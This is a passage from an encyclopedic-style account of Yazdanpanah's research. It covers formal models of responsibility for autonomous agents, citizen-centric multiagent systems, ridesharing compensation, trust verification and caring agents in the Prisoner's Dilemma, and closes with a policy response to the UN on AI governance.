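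In a similar example, a green car hits Alice, and a blue car that could have hit her does not, because the green car got there first. Yazdanpanah and colleagues go further here and count the two cars as sanctionable together. A court seems unlikely to fine the owner of a car that touched nobody, and the objection about Billy's missed throw is stronger here because money is at stake.

The table may also leave out some excuses. The manufacturer may have designed the car to put its passengers' safety first, which would rule out swerving into a barrier. Or a traffic law may have forbidden it to leave the road. Dastani and Yazdanpanah ask whether either would excuse the car, but do not answer. They think courts should decide, with the help of software that can reason about responsibility.

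### Why formal tools might make systems more trustworthy

*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of the argument and connects forward-looking responsibility with reliability, and backward-looking responsibility with legality. It has the same authors as the AAMAS paper, plus Sarvapali Ramchurn of Southampton.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose using degrees of responsibility to measure a system's reliability, or how well it copes with failures. If only one of three software agents can update a record, no other agent can take over when it fails. Allowing a second agent to update the record makes the system less efficient but more resilient. They therefore suggest that a system is more resilient when no agent has full responsibility.

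Whether an agent's degree of responsibility reflects the system's fragility depends on the formula. If either of two agents can update the record alone, Yazdanpanah and Dastani's 2015 formula gives each a degree of 1. If the update needs both agents, the formula gives each 1/2, although this system is more fragile. The Shapley value gives each 1/2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a backup from a dependency. Chockler and Halpern's causal measure does rise with fragility, giving each agent 1/2 when there is a backup and 1 when the update needs both. The position papers mention both the causal and the strategic approach as candidates and leave the comparison to later research.

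The argument about legality begins with an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another is acting themselves. The maxim is hard to apply to the owner of a driverless car, who gives it no direct instructions. After a crash, a judge might have to consider the owner, the makers of several components, the software designers and whoever runs the road network. If every accident needs an investigation like this, automation could add to the courts' workload while reducing work on the roads.

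Formal definitions could help identify which facts a car needs to record. To judge blame in Alice's case, for example, investigators need to know what each car could detect and which messages it received. Software could then analyse the records for the judge. This modest use of the research would be valuable even if the court disagreed with the software's verdict.

The papers are less clear about who would pay. The 2022 paper says it is not proposing to hold machines liable, but also says it is reasonable for any agent with some autonomy to take a degree of liability. These statements are compatible if a machine's owner or manufacturer takes on its share, but the paper does not develop such a rule.

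The AAMAS paper describes retribution as meaningless for a machine and treats sanctions as a way to change behaviour. It therefore proposes "responsibility-aware" agents. Before acting, such an agent would estimate its degree of responsibility for possible harm and the resulting penalty, and would value each option accordingly. For example, a self-driving car running late might slow down at a blind corner because the possible penalty outweighs the time saved.

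Sometimes every option breaks a norm. If a passenger urgently needs a hospital, a car can either speed or risk arriving too late. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want tools that rank norms in such cases. They propose a set of rankings based on different ethical theories because they do not want to impose a single one, so someone would still have to choose which ranking the car uses.

### The need for a complete description

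In a later poster, *Computational Responsibility for Trustworthy Citizen-Centric AI*, Yazdanpanah, Williams and Stein write that their formal models require an exhaustive specification of the context, which is the main practical limitation. The poster is undated but cites work from 2023.

In Alice's case, someone would have to list every relevant situation at the junction, what each car can do in it, and which situations each car cannot tell apart. An omission can reverse the verdict. If the list leaves out the options of stopping and turning left, the blue car appears to have had no alternative and counts as not responsible. Someone might manage to write such a list for one junction after an accident, but a car that reasons about its responsibilities as it drives would need one for every place it goes.

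The proposed remedy is a hybrid model that learns the context from data and then uses formal methods to reason about responsibility. The 2022 position paper had already suggested something similar for norms, which agents could learn as they change. Learning would reduce the work of describing the context, but it would also weaken the main advantage of formal methods. A proof about who could have avoided an accident is only as reliable as its model, and a learned model may contain unnoticed errors.

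### Recent work on responsibility gaps

The poster's example is an old legal puzzle about a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons the traveller's water and another, acting separately, empties the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst. Neither enemy could have prevented the death alone. This is a responsibility gap, or void, because the two are responsible as a group but it is unclear how much responsibility each has. The position papers suggest dividing the responsibility with methods such as the Shapley value, which would give each enemy 1/2, but note that these methods take too long to compute for large groups.

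In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) instead ask whether a decision procedure can avoid responsibility gaps in the first place. Pavel Naumov was in the same Southampton group as Yazdanpanah in 2022. Jiang and Naumov use the same basic test as the strategic work, but they trace it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, so the shared test alone is not evidence that the position papers influenced their paper.

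In one of its examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching costumes. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose at the same time and all pick different colours, nobody is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, then Bob and then Charles, each man could have matched her, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion, and want to avoid it because people can blame one another. If Bob and Charles choose before Ann, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

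This removes the gap, but only by placing all the responsibility on whoever chooses last. Changing the order also doesn't always work. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot save the prisoner, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency by agreeing. Neither is responsible under this test, whichever decides first.

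Jiang and Naumov also prove that such procedures are hard to check, even when each agent acts only once, in a fixed order. Checking that a procedure never produces diffusion is Π₂-complete, which roughly means that it is as hard as any question of the form "for every X, is there a suitable Y?" Checking that it never produces a gap is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every Z" to the question. Checking that it never produces either is only Π₂-complete, so it is probably easier than checking for gaps alone.

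## The lectureship at Southampton and recent research, 2022–2026

In October 2026 the university's website still listed Yazdanpanah as a lecturer in Electronics and Computer Science at Southampton and a visiting lecturer at Twente. The Twente courses that Yazdanpanah lists ended by 2021, so it is unclear what that post now involves. At Southampton, Yazdanpanah has taught on the software engineering group project and the individual project since 2021.

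Yazdanpanah also sits on the management board of SustAI, a centre that trains doctoral students in AI for sustainability, and is its champion for responsible research and innovation. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, supports both the centre and a project on Computational Agent Responsibility that Yazdanpanah advises. Within the department, Yazdanpanah coordinates the Ada Lovelace scholarship and serves on the equality, diversity and inclusion committee. Outside the university, Yazdanpanah helped organise the AAMAS conference in 2023 and co-chaired its demonstrations in 2024 with Luis Gustavo Nardin.

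Much of Yazdanpanah's research from these years belongs to Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), a project under Sebastian Stein's Turing AI Fellowship. Yazdanpanah is an academic collaborator on the project and works on responsibility and ridesharing. The University of Southampton also names Yazdanpanah as a researcher on AI Otherwise, which Stein leads with research fellow Sarah Kiden. The publication list of the university's Centre for Resilient Socio-Technical Systems includes two works by Yazdanpanah, including a 2024 piece with Kiden and Stein on the responsible use of citizen-centric AI. The listing alone does not show that Yazdanpanah holds a post at the centre.

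### Software agents that work for citizens

Besides his papers on responsibility, which are about who could have prevented a harm, Yazdanpanah has written about designing citizen-centric systems, which serve the people they affect. In *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023) criticise research in the field for usually treating members of the public as passive sources of data or simple rational decision-makers.

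They propose giving each person a personal software agent. It would learn its owner's preferences, keep the owner's data on a phone or with a trusted third party, and deal with companies and public services on the owner's behalf. For example, it might book a driverless taxi to work or run the washing machine when renewable electricity is cheap. The taxi company would receive only the data it needed for that trip. A new agent would have little data about its owner, so intermediaries could pool anonymised data to give it a starting point.

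Stein and Yazdanpanah set four requirements for such systems:

- **Citizen-aware.** The system learns what each person wants and needs, within the limits of that person's privacy preferences.
- **Citizen-beneficial.** It serves people's interests, and may offer incentives for socially useful behaviour such as using less energy.
- **Citizen-sensitive.** It makes fair decisions by standards that suit the setting. People may want fixed prices for healthcare but accept taxi fares that vary with supply.
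- **Citizen-auditable.** It explains its decisions to non-experts and lets them adjust its behaviour within the law.

Stein and Yazdanpanah discussed these ideas with people from 15 organisations at a workshop in September 2022, but the paper proposes a system that they did not build. The system's requirements can also conflict. A personal agent acts mainly for its owner, while a taxi service has to be fair to everyone, so an agent might exaggerate how urgently its owner needs a ride. Stein and Yazdanpanah recognise this danger and point to mechanism design, the study of rules that make honesty in each participant's interest.

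The proposal led to a series of workshops at AAMAS. According to Koohy's *C-MAS Workshop* (2023), the first, in London in May 2023, attracted more than 50 participants. Yazdanpanah was one of six organisers of the third, in Detroit. Du, Kokciyan and colleagues edited its proceedings, *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025* (2025). In *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models*, Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2025) propose basing citizen-centric systems on language models, partly because people could talk to them in ordinary language. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026), which Yazdanpanah wrote with Kiden, Stein and others, draws on three public workshops about AI agents.

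### Compensating passengers for a detour

Ridesharing is the most developed application. When a shared taxi picks up a new passenger, the people already on board may arrive later than expected. In *Online Decentralised Mechanisms for Dynamic Ridesharing*, Protopapas, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024) propose mechanisms in which the new passenger pays for the extra driving and compensates anyone the detour delays. Several cars offer a route and a price, and the new passenger picks the best offer.

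In the paper's example, a car is carrying one rider when a second asks for a trip that would take five minutes by the direct route. Driving costs £1 a minute, and both riders value a minute of their time at £1. The car could take three routes:

| Route | Second rider's delay | Extra driving | Compensation to first rider | Second rider's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up second, drop off second, drop off first | 6 minutes | £8 | £8 | £22 |
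| Pick up second, drop off first, drop off second | 8 minutes | £6 | £2 | £16 |
| Drop off first, pick up second, drop off second | 10 minutes | £8 | £0 | £18 |

The total includes the value of the second rider's lost time. The paper gives 21 for the top row because it counts one minute too few, but this does not affect the choice. The car offers the middle route, which also beats the offers from cars waiting at the two depots. The first rider arrives two minutes late but receives £2, so they are no worse off.

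Protopapas and colleagues proved that later passengers never leave a rider worse off than the original offer. They also simulated a city on a 50-by-50 grid, with groups of 100 to 1,000 riders, and compared their method with two others. In one, each car served its riders one at a time, in the order they requested rides. In the other, riders got 10% off for sharing with one person and 20% off for sharing with more, but no compensation for detours.

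Counting both price and delay, riders did about 14% better with compensation than with the queue, which came second. In another experiment, with more frequent requests and less patient riders, the advantage was about 50%. The discount scheme made the most attractive offers at booking, but later detours made the rides worse than offered.

The environmental results are weaker. The discount scheme needed the least driving in the first experiment, but the schemes did not clearly differ in the second. Protopapas and colleagues present ridesharing as a way to cut congestion and emissions, but their simulations mainly support compensation as a way to treat passengers better.

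Honesty is also only partly guaranteed. A rider who ignores future passengers cannot gain by lying, but one who can predict them sometimes can. Suppose a rider orders a car for a long trip down a straight road, and a second person gets in at the next stop for the same destination. The first rider has already agreed to pay for the whole trip, and the second pays nothing because they cause no detour. If the first rider had expected this, they could have requested a ride slightly later and let the other person pay most of the fare. Commuters who make the same trip every day might well learn to do this.

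That example also shows that the method is not entirely fair, since it protects the first rider from a loss but gives that rider none of the saving. The Shapley value, which Yazdanpanah used for industrial symbiosis, would split the cost of the shared trip equally.

*Fair and efficient ride-scheduling* (Ong, Protopapas and colleagues, 2024) applies similar ideas to a bus with no fixed timetable. Riders tell the service where and when they want to travel, and software votes for them on which stops to add. Riders do not have to reveal their plans to one another.

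### A game about ethical preferences

A personal agent may also need to know its owner's ethical views, which are harder to state in an app than travel times. *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, by Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), presents a video game for identifying these views. The game won the best demonstration award at AAMAS 2025. Jayati Deshmukh and Zijie Liang developed it with guidance from Yazdanpanah, Stein and Sarvapali Ramchurn, according to CCAIS's *Best Demo Award at AAMAS 2025* (2025).

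The player flies a drone that puts out fires in a city, and faces three kinds of dilemma:

- Two buildings are on fire at once, one with many people inside and one with few. This tests for utilitarianism, which favours the best total result.
- People need rescuing from a place that is dangerous for the drone, such as a fireworks store. This tests for courage, as an example of virtue ethics.
- There is a fire in a restricted area, such as an airport. This tests for deontology, the ethics of rules and duties.

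At the end, the game shows how closely the player's choices fit each theory. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that questionnaires work poorly because people do not fully know their own moral preferences and may give biased answers. A game at least records what people do under some pressure.

But a choice in the game can have several explanations. A player who sends the drone into the fireworks store may be showing courage, or may think that lives matter more than a machine. A utilitarian would often make the same choice. Sending the drone also puts the player in no danger, so the choice is a poor test of courage. Deshmukh and colleagues had not yet tested the game with real users or compared it with questionnaires, so the award recognises a promising demonstration. It remains open whether the game measures ethical preferences better than asking people directly.

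### Checking whether an agent deserves trust

People who delegate tasks to software also need to know when to rely on it. In *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) define "actual trust", in which one agent trusts another with a task only if it can verify that the other is able to do the task and committed to doing it. Many systems use reputation instead, but a delivery vehicle with a perfect record can't make a delivery if its battery is nearly empty.

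Event-B is a method for designing systems whose behaviour engineers can prove correct. They start with a simple mathematical model and add detail in stages, while software helps check that each new stage is consistent with the previous one. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use three stages, which they illustrate with a customer who wants 5 kg of groceries delivered:

1. The vehicle must be able to make the delivery.
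2. The customer must know what the vehicle can do.
3. The vehicle must have committed itself to this delivery. A fully charged vehicle round the corner may already have another job.

They use publicly announced commitments because an agent should not need access to another's private intentions. The proof software confirmed two properties in the initial model: no agent trusts itself with a task, and there is always some group to trust. At that stage, the second property requires only that at least one potential helper exist, whether or not it can do the task. Later stages add ability, knowledge and commitment.

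The model takes the list of who can do what as given, so the software can prove that a customer trusts only vehicles on the list, but not that a vehicle's battery will last the journey. Information about what each vehicle can do has to come from outside the model, and obtaining it is the harder part of the problem. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah call the work an initial step and say that they model trust in its simplest form. They returned to the subject with Dastani and others in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024).

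### Agents that care about others

In *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah, Stein and Ramchurn take a different approach to trust and responsibility. They focus on designing agents that give weight to one another's welfare from the start, rather than on working out who is to blame after a failure. They build on Computational Transcendence, a model that Deshmukh and Srinath Srinivasa published in 2022.

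Each agent has an elasticity γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it cares about others in general. It also has a distance d to each of its neighbours in a network. The weight it gives to a neighbour b is γ raised to the power of that distance:

w(b) = γ^d(b)

An agent with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5 to a neighbour at distance 1, and 0.25 to one at distance 2. Its utility is then a weighted average of its own payoff π(a) and its neighbours' payoffs:

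u(a) = [π(a) + Σ w(b) π(b)] / [1 + Σ w(b)]

Distances change with experience. A neighbour that contributes more than its share of the agent's rewards moves closer, and one that contributes less moves away.

**Trust through intermediaries.** Agents also meet others that are not their neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, a firm wants to buy from a supplier it has never dealt with, but both do business with the same third company. The model finds the shortest chain of connections between two agents and combines the distances along it:

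d = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/(αn))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the distances of the n links, and α is a scaling constant. If α is 1, the result is the geometric mean, so links of 1 and 4 give a distance of 2. If no chain connects two agents, the distance is infinite and they give each other no weight.

Under the new formula, if every link has a distance of 2 and α is 1, the combined distance is 2 however long the chain. The agent then trusts a friend of a friend of a friend as much as a friend, even though information usually becomes less reliable as it passes through more people. A very close link can also cancel out a very distant one. If the firm is close to the intermediary (0.1) but the intermediary distrusts the supplier (10), the combined distance is only 1. Deshmukh and colleagues plan to try other ways of choosing the chain, such as taking the most reliable one, but this alone would not solve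 either problem.

The agents in the simulations play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 6 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. A selfish player always does better by defecting, although both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Giving some weight to the other player changes this, but cooperating is best in both cases only if the weight is above 2/3. With a weight of 0.5, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 + 3 = 9 and defecting is worth 10. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting only 1.5. (The formula divides all four values by the same number, which does not affect the comparison.) An agent with this weight therefore does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a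 defector. The paper does not state exactly how its agents turn utilities into moves, so it is hard to tell how often they behave this way in the simulations.

Deshmukh and colleagues placed 25 agents in a random network. Each agent played every other agent for 100 rounds. The researchers then let the distances settle and had the agents play another 100 rounds. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. In the main comparison, almost 60% of games ended in mutual cooperation, and the agents earned more than both kinds of baseline agent. One kind chose at random, and the other copied the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat) but moved at random 10% of the time.

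The random moves make tit-for-tat a weak opponent. As Deshmukh and colleagues note, ordinary tit-for-tat players start by cooperating and never stop, so a population of them would reach 100% mutual cooperation and beat the new agents. They added the randomness to create variation, but do not report adding it to their own agents. A fairer test would give both kinds of agent the same error rate and include a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat that can recover from accidental defections.

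They also varied the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Games ending in mutual cooperation | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05–0.35) | 22% | 18,031 |
| Medium (0.35–0.65) | 64% | 26,125 |
| High (0.65–0.95) | 83% | 27,803 |

Going from low to medium elasticity raises the reward by 45%, and going from medium to high adds only another 6%. Deshmukh and colleagues highlight how well agents do with medium elasticity. But an average can hide exploitation. When one player defects and the other cooperates, they average 5 points, close to the 6 each would get if both cooperated, even though the cooperator gets nothing.

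The shape of the network matters too, though perhaps less than they suggest. They report fairly even rewards in the random network, while in two more realistic kinds a few agents earn a lot and many earn very little. Yet their measure of fairness, the product of all 25 agents' normalised rewards, falls only from 3.06 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the random network to 2.98 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2.64 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the other two. A 14% drop in a single agent's reward would explain the largest difference.

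Deshmukh and colleagues measure responsible behaviour by how often agents cooperate. This measure has some connection with Yazdanpanah's earlier definitions. When both players defect, the strategic test holds both responsible because either could have prevented that outcome by cooperating.

In some cases, a measure based on cooperation even matches common sense better than the strategic test. If one player defects and the other scores zero, both are responsible under the strategic test, because the victim could also have avoided the zero by defecting. The cooperation measure classes only the defector's move as irresponsible.

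But the measure leaves out anyone outside the game. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects cooperate by refusing to give evidence against each other. Companies that fix prices cooperate in the same sense. Both groups would score as perfectly responsible, whatever they did to their victims or customers. The measure also does not account for what agents knew, which tasks they had or which norms applied, all of which the 2021 papers treat as important. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they use one specific understanding of responsible behaviour and suggest exploring other ethical principles.

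They also say that the model can reduce exploitation, and that attackers could not get around it by behaving well at first. The reported simulations do not test this, because every agent in a run uses the same strategy. A natural next experiment would be to put a few permanent defectors among the caring agents, especially since an agent with a moderate weight may do best by giving in to them.

### The response to the United Nations

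Yazdanpanah has also contributed to policy advice. *Responsible AI Governance* (Kiden, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) is the network Responsible AI UK's response to a consultation on *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Its 25 authors include Yazdanpanah, Stein, Ramchurn, Deshmukh and Jennifer Williams, Yazdanpanah's co-author on the computational responsibility poster. They collected ideas through a survey with 13 responses and an online meeting of 20 people, then drafted the text together. According to the response, all the authors contributed equally, so its positions are those of the group.

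The group agrees with the UN body that AI could widen access to knowledge but also deepen inequality. It wants legally binding rules alongside voluntary guidance, and less reliance on companies regulating themselves. It cites the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty software led courts to wrongly convict more than 900 people who ran local branches. The group also thinks countries should regulate any AI system used on their territory, even if the company behind it is based elsewhere, and that the UN report should cover AI's environmental harms in more detail. It supports an independent scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, provided the new body guards against conflicts of interest.

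The group holds developers responsible for the systems they design and deploy, policymakers for holding developers to account, and users for their own choices. It makes an exception for people who had no clear choice, such as children whose schools use AI. The response cites Yazdanpanah's 2021 work to support developers' responsibility, but that work offers tests for deciding who is responsible in a particular case, not a general rule that developers are.

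The response is not entirely consistent about new laws. In one place the group calls for binding rules, but in another it describes "re-inventing the wheel" with new legislation as far from desirable and prefers more adaptive forms of governance. Basing binding rules on existing law, such as human rights law, would reconcile the two positions, and the group also recommends this. But the difference in emphasis is another reason not to read the document as a statement of any one author's views.
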